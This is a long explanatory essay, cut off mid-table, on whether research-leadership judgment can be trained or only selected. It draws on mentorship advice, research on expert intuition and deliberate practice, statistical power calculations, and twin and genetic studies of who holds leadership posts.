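# Can research-leadership judgment be trained, or only selected?

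## What the dispute is about and what would count as evidence

Research-leadership judgment is the ability to choose research questions, commit a group's effort to them, and decide when to change course. In a university, the person who most needs it is the principal investigator (PI), who heads a research group, sets its direction and answers for its funding. For example, a PI may have to decide whether to spend another year on a method that has given mixed results for a year. Nobody can look up the answer, and it may take a long time to find out that a choice was wrong.

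The part of this ability that concerns only ideas is called research taste, a sense of which problems, experiments and results are worth pursuing. *Research Taste*, a post by Raemon, patrickdward and Robertson on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical work on making AI systems do what people intend, defines it as the intuition that guides researchers "towards productive lines of inquiry". The rest of leadership judgment concerns people and money: how many of the group to put on a problem, whom to trust with it, and when to take them off it. Someone can have excellent research taste without ever having decided how other people spend their time.

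The dispute is over whether training can produce research-leadership judgment or organizations have to find people who already have it. The truth may also be some mixture. In AI alignment, the answer determines how funders should spend their money. MATS Research runs a fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors. It interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and reports that the field has too few senior people who can supervise others and set research agendas. If training can produce such people, the field should pay for it. Otherwise, the field should pay to search for them and stop expecting its junior staff to grow into the role.

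### Technical skill and rank are different things

Someone can be good at a job without being good at directing others in it. Some of the best data on this come from sales. *The Peter Principle Isn't Just Real, It's Costly* (NBER, 2018) describes a study by Alan Benson, Danielle Li and Kelly Shue of 214 firms, in which more than 1,500 employees were promoted into management. A salesperson with twice the sales had a 14.3 percent better chance of promotion, relative to the base rate. But among the new managers, having had twice the sales was associated with a 7.5 percent decline in each subordinate's sales. Managers who had worked in sales teams rather than alone did better on average.

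Firms promote weak sellers only when they see some other strength in them, so the weak sellers who become managers are not typical, and comparing them with promoted strong sellers cannot show that selling well makes people manage badly. Studying only people who already head laboratories creates the same problem, because those who got there with a thin publication record probably had some other strength. Sales is also very different from research, where a group leader needs technical knowledge to judge the work at all. Still, the warning that a record of good individual work is weak evidence about leadership applies to research too.

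Holding a post is weak evidence too. Psychologists distinguish leadership emergence, how much others see someone as a leader, from leadership effectiveness, how well that person guides a unit toward its goals. In *Narcissism and Leadership*, Grijalva, Harms and colleagues (2015) pooled earlier studies and found that narcissism is associated with emergence but has no overall relationship with observers' ratings of effectiveness. Narcissists tend to be extraverted, which accounts for their emergence. They also rate their own leadership highly, but their supervisors, peers and subordinates do not. In one earlier study that Grijalva and colleagues describe, members of leaderless discussion groups found the narcissists among them confident and entertaining after the first meeting, but hostile, arrogant and cold some weeks later.

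Becoming a PI is at least partly a case of leadership emergence, which means coming to be seen or chosen as a leader. Counting how many trainees went on to run laboratories therefore does not measure judgment, and neither does surveying laboratory heads about how well they lead.

### Three positions

People who hold that judgment is mostly learned say that novices lack it because they have seen the results of few research decisions. Neel Nanda, in *My research process*, calls taste "largely learned", though he grants that talent plays an important role. Chris Olah, in *Research Taste Exercises*, argues that nobody can have taste without theoretical knowledge and close contact with research. On this view, two people who start out equal should end up with very different judgment if one gets much better practice and feedback, and a good program should be able to supply what the other missed.

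The opposing view treats judgment as a trait that an organization has to identify. Its supporters can point to students who share courses, supervisors and equipment but still differ greatly in what they choose to work on. They can also ask for a curriculum that reliably produces people with new agendas. In *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, yams, Jones and colleagues (2024) drew on an earlier round of 31 interviews for MATS. They called people who create research directions Connectors and wrote that there is "no formula for generating or identifying" them. A few interviewees thought a measure of general intelligence was enough to spot a promising Connector. Most did not, and yams, Jones and colleagues describe Connectors as maturing through long reading and regular argument with other researchers, so their evidence only partly supports the trait view.

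A middle view is that training works, but only on people with some prior aptitude. MATS has admitted fellows on roughly this principle. Yams, Jones and colleagues explain that it is more reliable to select applicants who are "90 percent of the way there" than to bring even a fast learner up from nothing. The fellowship's research phase lasted 10 weeks at the time, while the skills in question take years to build, so they were describing what a short program can do. An applicant may also have covered the first 90 percent through talent or through a good doctoral supervisor.

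The three positions predict different results. Suppose a fellowship raises the chance of later leading research from 20 to 35 percent among applicants who score high on an aptitude test, but leaves it at 2 percent among the other applicants (these figures are invented). That pattern would favor the view that training works only for people who already have aptitude. Similar gains in both groups would favor the learned view, and no gain in either would favor the trait view, at least for that fellowship. Data from a program that admits only high scorers cannot distinguish the first pattern from the second, because they don't show how training affects everyone else.

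### Four claims inside "it can only be selected"

The statement that research-leadership judgment "can only be selected" sounds like a single claim. It contains four:

1. Differences between people in judgment are stable over a career.
2. The differences arise before the research career begins.
3. No feasible training changes them.
4. Selectors can see them early, before the person has led anything.

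Any of these can be true while another is false, as some made-up cases show.

Training can change differences between people that were stable without it. Members of a running club might finish in the same order every year until a coach trains the three slowest and they move to the front. If the coach instead trains everybody, they might all run faster but still finish in the same order. A funder who needs more people above a certain standard would care about the faster times, even if the order never changed.

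Stable differences can also start late. Two equally promising doctoral students might join different groups, one where the supervisor makes the student defend every choice of project for five years, and another where the supervisor assigns the projects. The gap that opens between them may last for the rest of their careers.

Early differences may be easy to reduce through teaching. For example, students start graduate school with very unequal knowledge of statistics, and a good course can close much of the gap.

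Judgment might also be fixed by the age of 20 but show itself only once a person has run a group for several years. Funders should like this case least, because neither training nor early selection would work. They could only give many people small projects to lead and keep backing the ones who do well. Yams, Jones and colleagues report something close to this difficulty with early selection. Their interviewees found Connectors extremely hard to identify in advance, and the most widely supported method was extended conversation with several experts, usually over weeks.

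Finally, judgment may be trainable even if we can identify early who will be best at it. A violin teacher may be able to tell at an audition which child will play best in five years, even though none of them will learn to play without lessons.

Each claim needs its own evidence. Records that follow the same scientists for decades can help show whether differences in judgment are stable, but a finding that leading scientists stay ahead for thirty years would not show whether training works. Twin studies and scores from before graduate school bear on whether the differences originate early. Testing whether selectors can see the differences early requires comparing forecasts they wrote down in advance with what the candidates later did. Testing whether training works requires comparing trained people with similar untrained people. One successful program would refute the claim that no feasible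 training works, but one failed program would not prove it.

### Treatment effects and selection effects

A treatment effect is the difference between what a program's participants achieve and what they would have achieved without it. A selection effect is a preexisting difference between participants and others that explains later success.

Here is an invented example. A fellowship admits 100 people, and ten years later 30 of them lead research. Of those 30, 25 would have done so anyway. The program's effect is then 5 percentage points, not 30. Now add a comparison group, also invented: 100 rejected applicants, of whom 10 later lead research. The fellows are 20 points ahead of them. Fifteen of those points come from whom the program admitted and 5 from what it did for them. Its staff could truthfully report that 30 percent of alumni lead research and that alumni do so at three times the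 rate of rejected applicants, and a reader would still not know that the training accounts for so little. (Five additional research leaders might be well worth the money. That is a separate question.)

Nobody can observe the 25, because fellows cannot both attend and not attend. The cleanest solution is a lottery. If a program has 200 qualified applicants for 100 places and draws names at random, the careers of the applicants who weren't drawn show roughly what the winners would have done without the program. Where no one has held a lottery, researchers look for a natural experiment, an outside event or rule that exposed some people to a program or a mentor and not others, roughly by chance.

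Even a program that admits applicants by lottery may have too few people to detect its effect. Suppose the true rates of going on to lead research are 30 percent for those admitted and 25 percent for those not. With 100 people in each group, chance alone typically moves the measured difference by about 6 points, which is more than the effect itself. A trial would need about 1,250 people per group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a real 5-point effect at the usual threshold for statistical significance. Most fellowships admit far fewer, and leadership takes years to appear. If a small program finds no clear effect on who ends up leading research, that is therefore very weak evidence either way.

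### Reading the numbers

A *correlation* measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Its square is the share of variation in one that goes with variation in the other, so a correlation of 0.3 corresponds to 9 percent. It measures only straight-line relationships. Grijalva and colleagues found zero correlation between narcissism and effectiveness because the relationship was curved, with leaders in the middle range of narcissism doing best.

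The *standardized effect size* (d) is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average. If training has an effect of d = 0.5 and scores follow a bell curve, the average trained person scores higher than about 69 percent of untrained people.

*Heritability* is the share of variation in a trait, within one population and environment, that is associated with genetic differences. It does not measure how fixed the trait is. If every student received identical training, environmental differences would shrink and heritability would rise, even if the training had improved everybody. High heritability is therefore some evidence that differences arise early, but almost no evidence that training cannot change them.

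*Reliability* is the consistency of a measurement when someone repeats it or another judge makes it. For judgments of research it can be very low. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, to score 135 research proposals written by an AI model. Four researchers scored each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before discussion, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. After discussion, agreement was 49 percent across all confidence levels, so discussion on its own did not help. Agreement after discussion was 68 percent when counting only judgments in which the researcher reported strong confidence, but that figure rests on only 65 comparisons. Some disagreements were about whether a technique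 would work, and others arose because someone had misread the proposal. More senior judges might agree more often, and judges who agree can still be wrong. But if researchers in the field cannot agree on which proposal is better, a selector's verdict on an applicant's taste may depend heavily on who happens to read the application.

*Predictive validity* is the correlation between a selection score and later performance. In classical test theory, unreliable measures limit this correlation, which cannot exceed the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If both reliabilities are 0.5, even a perfect underlying relationship will produce a correlation of 0.5. The correlation is lower still when programs follow only the people they admitted, because those people differ less from one another than the applicants did.

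All of this assumes that later performance can be measured, but there is no agreed measure of research judgment. Citation counts are the usual choice. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) object that citations also reflect the visibility of the author and laboratory and the prestige of the journal, and they note that few researchers have systematically measured taste in people. Instead of counting citations, they showed people a project's goal and results and asked them to choose between two possible next steps, one of which the project's authors had recommended. In a pilot with ten participants, 61 percent of choices matched the authors' recommendation, but nobody yet knows whether the recommended steps were the better ones.

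## The parts of research leadership and the conditions for learning them

A research leader makes several kinds of decision, and the same person can be good at one kind and poor at another. Six parts cover most of the job:

1. *Choosing problems*: deciding which question the group should spend the next year or two on.
2. *Designing and interpreting experiments*: picking a test that can tell two explanations apart, and judging whether an odd result is a discovery or a bug.
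3. *Setting priorities and stopping projects*: deciding which of five projects gets the best student, and which one ends.
4. *Supervising people*: judging how much freedom a student can handle and when to step in.
5. *Winning resources*: persuading funders, employers and recruits to back the work.
6. *Keeping conviction without losing accuracy*: carrying on through months of failed attempts while still noticing if the idea is wrong.

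Nanda's account of research taste covers the first three parts and the last. He has supervised more than 20 papers, mostly in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally. He uses "taste" broadly, to mean good judgment wherever a project offers no quick way to find the right answer. He traces it to four ingredients. The first is intuition, the quick feeling that an idea is promising or a dead end. The second is a conceptual framework, knowing the field's methods and results well enough to explain why an experiment would fail. The third is a picture of which problems matter and what others have tried, and the fourth is enough conviction to keep going when results are bad. His account leaves out most of the work of supervising people and raising money.

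Nanda compares learning taste to training a neural network. Intuition starts poor and improves with examples, but the examples arrive slowly, because a researcher may wait months to learn whether a project idea was good. He suggests getting more examples by asking a mentor, reading papers, and choosing early projects that give partial results quickly. To learn more from each example, he suggests that students predict a mentor's answer and reasons before asking which of two experiments to run, then work out what the mentor knew that they didn't. This is one experienced supervisor's advice, and he does not compare students who followed it with students who did not. But it depends on the claim that experience improves judgment if the feedback is good enough, which psychologists have studied in many other occupations.

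### When experience makes intuition trustworthy

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while Gary Klein spent much of his studying firefighters and other professionals whose intuition was remarkably good. When they compared their views in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), they were surprised to find that they mostly agreed. They hold that skilled intuition is a form of recognition and that it requires two conditions. The environment must contain valid cues, which are signs that reliably predict what happens next, and people must have an adequate chance to learn those cues through long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback.

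A fire commander's work meets both conditions. A building that is about to collapse usually gives some sign of it, and an experienced commander has seen many fires. A stock trader's work doesn't meet the first condition, because if public information could predict a share's price, the price would already reflect it. The second condition can fail even when the first is met, as when firefighters face a skyscraper fire with unexpected damage to the heat shielding, which may be a regular situation that they have never had the chance to learn.

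Skill is possible even when outcomes are uncertain. Kahneman and Klein count poker as a high-validity environment because good play reliably improves the odds, even though good players lose many hands. But research leaders choose far fewer projects than the thousands of hands a poker player can play.

Researchers seem to have valid cues for some of their decisions. Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau, who found real expertise among physicists and mathematicians but poor performance among personnel selectors and college admissions officers. The head of a physics laboratory has to both judge the physics and choose the students. Shanteau listed nurses, physicians and auditors under both expertise and poor performance. Auditors, for example, may judge accounts receivable well and signs of fraud badly. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the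 rule among professionals.

Nanda is more hopeful about transfer. He regards good judgment as a fairly general skill and says that improving one facet of taste often helps with the others. Neither side has tested this on research leaders. Some transfer among the technical parts is plausible, because knowing what a method can do helps with both designing experiments and choosing problems. That knowledge seems less likely to help a PI notice that a student is struggling.

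Plentiful feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called environments where this happens "wicked". His example, which Kahneman and Klein retell, is an early 20th-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease he had predicted.

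A laboratory can work in the same way. Suppose a PI feels sure that one of her projects will succeed, so she gives it her best postdoctoral researcher and most of her own time. It succeeds, and she concludes that she can tell which projects will do well. Stopping projects also distorts the feedback, because a stopped project produces no further results. If she stops good projects too early, she may never find out, and her decisions will continue to look right to her.

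She also can't rely on feeling sure. Kahneman and Klein conclude that people have no internal signal that separates a skilled intuition from a bad one. Confidence often depends on how consistent the available information is, so several weak pieces of evidence that repeat one another can make someone very confident. This is a serious problem for the sixth part of the job. Nanda has noticed that researchers generally gain conviction long before their intuitions are correct. He advises them to act confidently enough to keep a project moving, step back regularly to doubt it, and let some exciting ideas fail. Although he believes taste is largely learned, he thinks conviction depends more on personality and preference than the other ingredients of taste do, so he expects training to help less with it.

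Kahneman and Klein recommend the premortem, in which the members of a team imagine that their plan has ended in disaster, spend two minutes writing down why, and then read out their reasons, starting with the leader. The aim is to bring out doubts that people tend to keep to themselves once an organization has committed to a plan. A PI could start using this right away, but it might well improve one decision without making her any better at the next, which is a reason to count it as a good group habit rather than as training.

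### How much practice explains

Learning from good feedback can happen by accident on the job, or somebody can arrange it. Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer (1993) set out the best-known theory of arranged learning in *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance*. They argued that many characteristics once taken for innate talent result from at least ten years of intense practice. Their evidence included violinists at a music academy. By age 20, the best group had practiced for more than 10,000 hours on average, compared with about 7,800 for a good group and 4,600 for the least accomplished group.

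*Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice* (Ericsson and Harwell, 2019) lists specific criteria for deliberate practice. A qualified teacher assesses the individual trainee and sets a goal that the trainee can picture. The teacher also describes an activity for reaching the goal, and the activity gives immediate feedback on each attempt. The trainee then makes repeated attempts, revising each time.

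Experimental design can come fairly close to this. A supervisor could give a student the question behind a finished experiment, ask for a design, point out what it fails to control for, and have the student try again that afternoon. Choosing problems fits much less well, because nobody can choose the same problem twenty times and see what happens each time, and the teacher does not know the right answer. Ericsson and colleagues noted that an expert needs only to master a field's existing knowledge and techniques, while an eminent achievement has to go beyond them.

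Long experience is no substitute for these conditions. Ericsson and Harwell describe a comparison of two groups of professional pianists. The older group, aged 52 to 68, had practiced alone for an average of 57,739 hours and the younger group for 17,927, but the older pianists played no better on the tests. Ericsson and Harwell argue that most of the later practice only maintained existing skills, though aging may also have cancelled some of the benefit. A PI who has run a laboratory for 25 years may likewise have spent most of that time repeating decisions without getting better at them.

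How much of the difference between people does practice explain? Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014), in *Deliberate Practice and Performance*, pooled 88 studies with 11,135 participants, each of which compared people's accumulated practice with their performance. They later revised their figures in a 2018 *Corrigendum*. The table gives the original percentages alongside the revised ones, which Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020) report in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*

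| Domain | Variation in performance explained by practice, 2014 | After correction | Results pooled, 2014 | Participants, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 26% | 24% | 11 | 1,291 |
| Music | 21% | 23% | 28 | 1,259 |
| Sports | 18% | 20% | 60 | 2,633 |
| Education | 4% | 5% | 51 | 5,631 |
| Professions | less than 1% | 1% | 7 | 321 |

The bottom row rests on only 321 people, so it is weaker evidence against training research leaders than it looks. The original correlation was 0.05, and the significance level Macnamara and colleagues report implies a plausible range from about −0.15 to 0.25. They also sorted all the activities by how predictable the task is. In the 2014 analysis, practice explained 24 percent of the variation in highly predictable activities such as running, 12 percent in moderately predictable ones such as fencing, and 4 percent in unpredictable ones such as handling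 an aviation emergency. This pattern is based on many more people than the professions row, and it fits Kahneman and Klein's first condition. Choosing research problems probably belongs near the unpredictable end.

Ericsson rejected this as a test of his theory. He and Harwell objected that Macnamara and colleagues counted many activities that are not deliberate practice, including lectures, team training and, in one study of athletes, watching their sport on television. They went back to the same studies and kept only results where performance was measurably and repeatedly superior, the practice aimed to improve that performance, and people practiced alone or under individual supervision. In the fourteen results that remained, practice explained 29 percent of the variation in performance, or 61 percent after a correction for unreliable measurement.

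Much of that increase comes from the correction. Ericsson and Harwell assumed a reliability of 0.6 for people's recall of how much they had practiced and 0.8 for the measures of performance. Hambrick and colleagues had assumed 0.8 for practice in an earlier reanalysis of chess and music, partly because Ericsson's own publications had reported similar figures. If both reliabilities are 0.8, the 29 percent becomes about 46 percent. Whether practice explains most of the variation therefore depends on how well people remember their hours. The two sides also disagree about what counts as deliberate practice. Hambrick and colleagues point out that Ericsson at one stage rejected 87 of the 88 studies, including some of his own that he had previously cited in support of his view.

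Neither side has a useful estimate for research leadership. No result from the professions met Ericsson and Harwell's criteria, and both sides measure differences between people, which can remain even when training improves everyone, as with the running club. Hambrick and colleagues accept that training can produce massive gains, and they cite a student who went from remembering 7 random digits to 79 with more than 200 hours of practice. The low figure for professions is therefore poor evidence against training, though it is better evidence against assuming that the PI with the most years of experience has the best judgment.

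### Rating the feedback

The six parts of research leadership differ greatly in how fast, clear and frequent their feedback is. The ratings below are rough judgments, since nobody has measured these differences. The ratings for the technical parts follow Nanda, who thinks people get feedback on running experiments within minutes or hours, on priorities and changes of direction within weeks, and on the quality of research ideas only after months.

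| Part | Speed | Clarity | Frequency | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing problems | Months to years | Low, because the outcome also depends on execution and luck | A few choices a year | Journals publish few failures |
| Designing and interpreting experiments | Hours to weeks | Fairly high | Weekly or daily | A bug can look like a finding |
| Setting priorities and stopping projects | Weeks to months; often never for stopped projects | Low | Monthly | Favored projects get the best people |
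| Supervising people | Days for a single conversation, years for a student's development | Mixed | Daily contact, but with few people | Students may hide problems from the person who writes their references |
| Winning resources | Months | High on the decision, lower on the reasons | A few applications a year | Reviewers may fund what is fashionable |
| Keeping conviction without losing accuracy | Months to years | Low | A few times per project | Early luck |

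Experimental design is by far the best candidate for training. Winning resources has clearer feedback than most other parts of research leadership, but a researcher who learns from it learns what reviewers like. That skill is useful, but it could lead her to choose worse problems.

Supervision involves two skills with different feedback. A PI can see within a week whether a student understood her explanation. She may have to wait until her students leave to see whether she gave them the right amount of independence, and by then she will have supervised only a handful of people, all of whom differed in other ways. Good students do well even under bad supervisors, which makes the supervisors look better than they are.

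### Why project outcomes teach so slowly

To see the trouble with choosing problems, suppose a PI could pick projects by either of two rules. Her projects would succeed 20 percent of the time under the first rule and 30 percent under the second. The second rule would produce 50 percent more successes, which would matter a great deal over a career. She doesn't know these rates and hopes to find the better rule by trying both.

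Say she wants a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance (5 percent, two-sided). The standard approximation for the number of projects she needs under each rule is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7) ÷ (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 290

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the four-in-five chance. The middle term measures how much success and failure vary by luck under the two rules, and the last is the square of the difference she hopes to detect. She needs about 290 projects under each rule, or 580 in all, which will take 145 years if her group starts four projects a year.

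She doesn't need statistical significance to start leaning toward one way of working. After ten projects under each rule, which would take her five years, the better rule has about a 60 percent chance of being ahead, an 18 percent chance of being level, and a 22 percent chance of being behind. After 60 projects under each, which would take a thirty-year career, its chance of being ahead rises to about 88 percent. Her record therefore gives her some information, but most of it comes too late to use.

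In practice, learning would be harder, because she would have to alternate the two rules while her staff, funding and field stayed much the same, and few PIs follow a definite rule. But she could detect a very bad rule much sooner. With 60 projects under each rule, she would have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference between 20 percent and about 43 percent. People can probably learn from experience to avoid terrible projects long before they learn to tell good ones from slightly better ones.

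### Getting more from each project

People who think judgment is learned can reasonably object that this calculation treats each project as a single success or failure, when no researcher learns only from final outcomes. Mentors react to ideas before anyone has tried them, experiments give partial results along the way, and a researcher who writes down predictions can check each one separately.

One way to test the reply is to grade projects on a finer scale than success or failure. Suppose project quality follows a bell curve, and a project succeeds if its quality is above some bar. A rule that raises the success rate from 20 to 30 percent then raises average quality by about 0.32 standard deviations. If the PI could grade every finished project's quality perfectly, she would need about 156 projects under each rule instead of 290, which is far fewer but still more than a career's worth.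 Better grading of finished projects is therefore not enough, and the extra information has to come from a faster source.

Students can learn faster from a mentor's reactions than from the outcomes of their own projects. Suppose a mentor can react to ten project ideas in an hour, and the mentor's scores correlate at 0.5 with the quality the projects would turn out to have. Each reaction is much less informative than a perfect grade, so a student would need about 624 of them for ideas generated under each rule. At ten an hour, that would take about 125 hours, or two and a half years of weekly one-hour meetings. On these assumptions, a student could learn the difference between the rules within a doctorate, while the PI could not learn it from her own projects in a lifetime.

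The result depends heavily on how good the mentor is. If the correlation is 0.2, the same lesson takes about 780 hours, or more than 15 years of weekly meetings. A correlation of 0.2 may be closer to the truth in AI safety, where the researchers in Baig and colleagues' study agreed on which proposal was better only slightly more often than chance. The calculation also assumes that the mentor's errors favor neither rule. If the mentor prefers the kind of project that the worse rule produces, more meetings will make the student more confident in that rule. Good mentors may be the fastest available source of judgment, but anyone relying on them still has to find out which mentors are good.

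Partial results are limited in a different way, because they show little about whether a project matters. A two-week pilot can show that a method does not work on a small case, which is excellent feedback on whether the project is feasible, but even an experiment that goes perfectly from the first day can answer an unimportant question.

Written predictions stop people from deciding afterwards that they knew it all along. If a researcher writes down 100 predictions with 70 percent confidence and only 50 come true, she can be nearly certain that she is overconfident. She could make and check that many in a year if they are about next week's experiments. Checking as many predictions about which research direction will matter in five years would take far longer, and if expertise is as fractionated as Kahneman and Klein think, being well calibrated about experiments may not help much with predicting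 which research directions will matter.

The reply works well for designing experiments and for judging whether a problem is feasible. It works less well for judging importance, where the only quick feedback is other people's opinion. It also doesn't help much with deciding when to stop a project, unless the group makes a deliberate effort to collect the missing information. The group could continue a few of the projects it would normally end, on a small budget, or check every year whether other laboratories have succeeded with the ideas it dropped. Either would let a PI find out how often she gives up too soon.

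### Knowledge that experts cannot state

Mentors often can't explain their reasons, which makes it harder to learn from them. The philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term "tacit knowledge" for knowledge that people can use but cannot fully put into words, and he thought apprentices acquire it by working alongside a master. The sociologist Harry Collins found a clear case in the early 1970s, when he studied laboratories trying to copy a new gas laser, the TEA laser. Every laboratory that succeeded had personal contact with people who already knew how to make one work, and none succeeded from written sources alone.

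Some tacit knowledge can be taught in a course, however. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive. The nurses could not at first say how they knew. Researchers interviewed them about particular infants and drew out a list of signs. Some were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. In another study, researchers confirmed the findings with nurses at a different hospital and turned them into a training program for new staff.

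Interviewers could question PIs in the same way, asking about particular projects they started or stopped rather than their philosophy of research. Nanda advises students to do a simple version of this by repeating a mentor's reasoning back in their own words and asking what they missed. With nurses, a blood test could soon show whether an intuition was right, but no such test exists for a PI's hunch about a research direction. Interviewers could therefore learn which cues a PI uses without learning whether those cues are any good.

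Apprentices have the same problem. A student who works with a successful PI for five years will pick up both her sound hunches and habits that didn't contribute to her success, and she may not be able to tell him which are which. Working under a second mentor with a different record would help, because he could at least see where the two disagree and ask why.

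## Twin studies and personality predictors of leadership

Students of the same mentor may already differ in confidence or mathematical ability when they arrive, and people who think judgment has to be selected believe these differences explain most of what happens later. Psychologists have studied the origins of leadership using twins, DNA, and tests of personality and ability. Most have studied who becomes a manager, so their results are only indirect evidence about who can run a research group well.

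### How twins yield a heritability estimate

Identical twins share all of their genes. Fraternal twins share, on average, half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds usually grow up in the same family at the same time, so if identical twins resemble each other more than fraternal twins do, genes are a likely reason. Falconer's formula, named after the geneticist Douglas Falconer, turns that extra resemblance into an estimate of heritability:

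h² = 2(r_identical − r_fraternal)

Here r is the correlation between one twin's score and the other's. The formula assumes that twins resemble each other for two reasons, their genes (A) and the environment they share (C). Identical twins share both fully, so their correlation is A + C. Fraternal twins share only half the genes, so theirs is A/2 + C. Subtracting the fraternal correlation from the identical one leaves A/2, and doubling that gives A, the heritability.

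Suppose identical twins correlate at 0.50 on some measure of leadership and fraternal twins at 0.35 (both figures are invented). Heritability is then 2 × (0.50 − 0.35) = 0.30, or 30 percent of the variation. Shared environment accounts for another 20 percent, because 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20. The other 50 percent comes from whatever makes identical twins differ, including separate experiences, luck and measurement error.

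The accuracy of the estimate depends on several assumptions. The first is that identical twins' environments are no more alike than fraternal twins' in ways that affect leadership. If identical twins spend more time together and one persuades the other to apply for a promotion, the formula attributes the resulting similarity to genes, and the estimate comes out too high. The second is that the effects of genes add up. If one gene changes the effect of another, identical twins share the whole combination and fraternal twins usually don't, which also makes the estimate too high. The third is that people don't marry partners like themselves. If ambitious people marry each other, any fraternal twins they have share more than half of the relevant genes, and the estimate comes out too low. The last is that genes have the same influence in every environment, which may be false for leadership.

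### Twin studies of who holds leadership posts

Arvey, Rotundo and colleagues (2006), in *The determinants of leadership role occupancy*, studied 119 pairs of identical and 94 pairs of fraternal male twins born in Minnesota between 1961 and 1964. They asked each man which managerial or supervisory positions he had held, and scored the most senior one on a scale that went up to 7 for "president". They also asked in how many professional associations he had served as a leader, then put the two scores on a common scale and averaged them. They estimated that genes accounted for 30 percent of the variation in this average, with a plausible range of 14 to 44 percent.

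That range is narrower than the twin data alone can justify. With so few pairs, an estimate from Falconer's formula would typically be off by about 26 percentage points by chance, almost as much as the estimate itself. Arvey and colleagues instead fitted several models to the data and chose one without shared environment because including it did not improve the fit. In that model, the identical twins' correlation alone is an estimate of heritability, which makes the result look much more precise. If shared environment does matter, the model counts its effect as genetic, which in the invented example above would raise the estimate from 30 percent to 50 percent or more. Arvey and colleagues acknowledge that their sample gave them little power to detect a poor fit.

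They tested the opposite model, with shared environment but no genetic influence, and it fitted significantly worse. When Zhang, Ilies and Arvey later used 183 pairs from the same group of men, the difference in fit was no longer statistically significant. This one sample is therefore fairly weak evidence that genes matter at all.

Similar results from other samples strengthen the case. Arvey, Zhang and colleagues (2007), in *Developmental and genetic determinants of leadership role occupancy among women*, estimated heritability at 32 percent from 107 identical and 89 fraternal pairs of women. De Neve, Mikhaylov and colleagues (2013), in *Born to lead?*, estimated it at 24 percent from the American National Longitudinal Study of Adolescent Health (Add Health). Their 2010 draft describes 560 twin pairs and a measure of whether each person supervised others at work. Chaturvedi, Zyphur and colleagues,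 in *The heritability of emergent leadership*, also found a significant genetic component among 12,112 Swedish twins.

Genes therefore probably have some influence on who becomes a boss. But all of these studies assume that other people treat identical twins no more alike than fraternal twins, so their agreement cannot show that this assumption is true.

### Looking at the DNA itself

A twin study estimates how much of the variation is genetic but doesn't identify any genes. De Neve and colleagues also looked for a particular gene and reported that a variant called rs4950 was associated with holding a supervisory role. They found the association again in a second American sample, the Framingham Heart Study.

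There are good reasons to doubt De Neve and colleagues' finding. *A Re-evaluation of Candidate Gene Studies for Well-Being* explains that hundreds or thousands of variants influence most psychological traits, and nearly all of them have tiny effects. Detecting effects that small often takes several hundred thousand people, while De Neve and colleagues had about 4,000. An association De Neve had reported between life satisfaction and a variant of a serotonin gene had already failed to hold up when he and his colleagues examined an enlarged sample from the same data, according to *Genetics of Wellbeing and Its Components*.

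Song, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Genetics, leadership position, and well-being*, had a large enough sample for a proper search, with records from 248,640 people of European ancestry in UK Biobank, a large health study. They classed the 17 percent with managerial occupation codes as leaders. They ran a genome-wide association study, which tested about 9.8 million common genetic variants one at a time. With so many tests, some variants will look important by chance, so researchers accept only extremely strong associations. Song and colleagues found one such variant for holding a leadership position and eight more for a related score of how much managing each person's job demanded. None of the nine was in the gene that contains rs4950.

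From the same data, Song and colleagues estimated that common variants account for 3 to 9 percent of the variation in holding a leadership position, compared with about 30 percent in twin studies. They offer several reasons for the gap. Their method measures only the additive effects of common variants, so it misses non-additive effects, rare variants and larger structural changes in the DNA. It may also underestimate the effects it does measure. Crude measurement of leadership may lower the figure further, since a job title is a poor guide to how much someone leads. In research on well-being, correcting for measurement error raised a comparable estimate from 5–10 percent to 12–18 percent. The twin studies could also be too high, because they overestimate heritability if other people treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins.

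Nobody could use these results to choose leaders, whatever the true figure is. Song and colleagues combined the small genetic effects into a score for each person in a separate sample. People in the top fifth of scores had 1.22 times the odds of holding a leadership position as people in the bottom fifth. For example, if 16 percent of the bottom fifth held leadership positions, about 19 percent of the top fifth would. The score explained only 0.04 percent of the variation beyond what age and sex explained.

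### How family environment changes the estimate

In *Beyond genetic explanations for leadership*, Zhang, Ilies and Arvey (2009) asked whether genes influence leadership equally in all families. They returned to the Minnesota men and added three measures of their adolescence: family status, parental support, and conflict with parents. Family status combined the father's occupation with the mother's education, and the men reported the other two from memory.

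Zhang and colleagues concluded that a rich environment helps everyone, so genes matter most to people who have to overcome difficulties alone. In their model, heritability was 76 percent for men whose family status was one standard deviation below average, 18 percent at the average, and 1 percent at one standard deviation above it. The opposite result was also plausible, because a rich environment might let people with a talent for leadership develop it, which would make genes matter more.

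These are very large differences to draw from 170 pairs of twins, and the raw correlations only partly support them. The table shows the correlations Zhang and colleagues report for men below and above average on each measure, the estimate Falconer's formula gives from those correlations, and their model's estimate at one standard deviation below or above average.

| Adolescence | Identical twins' correlation | Fraternal twins' correlation | Falconer estimate | Model estimate |
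|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low family status | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.76 |
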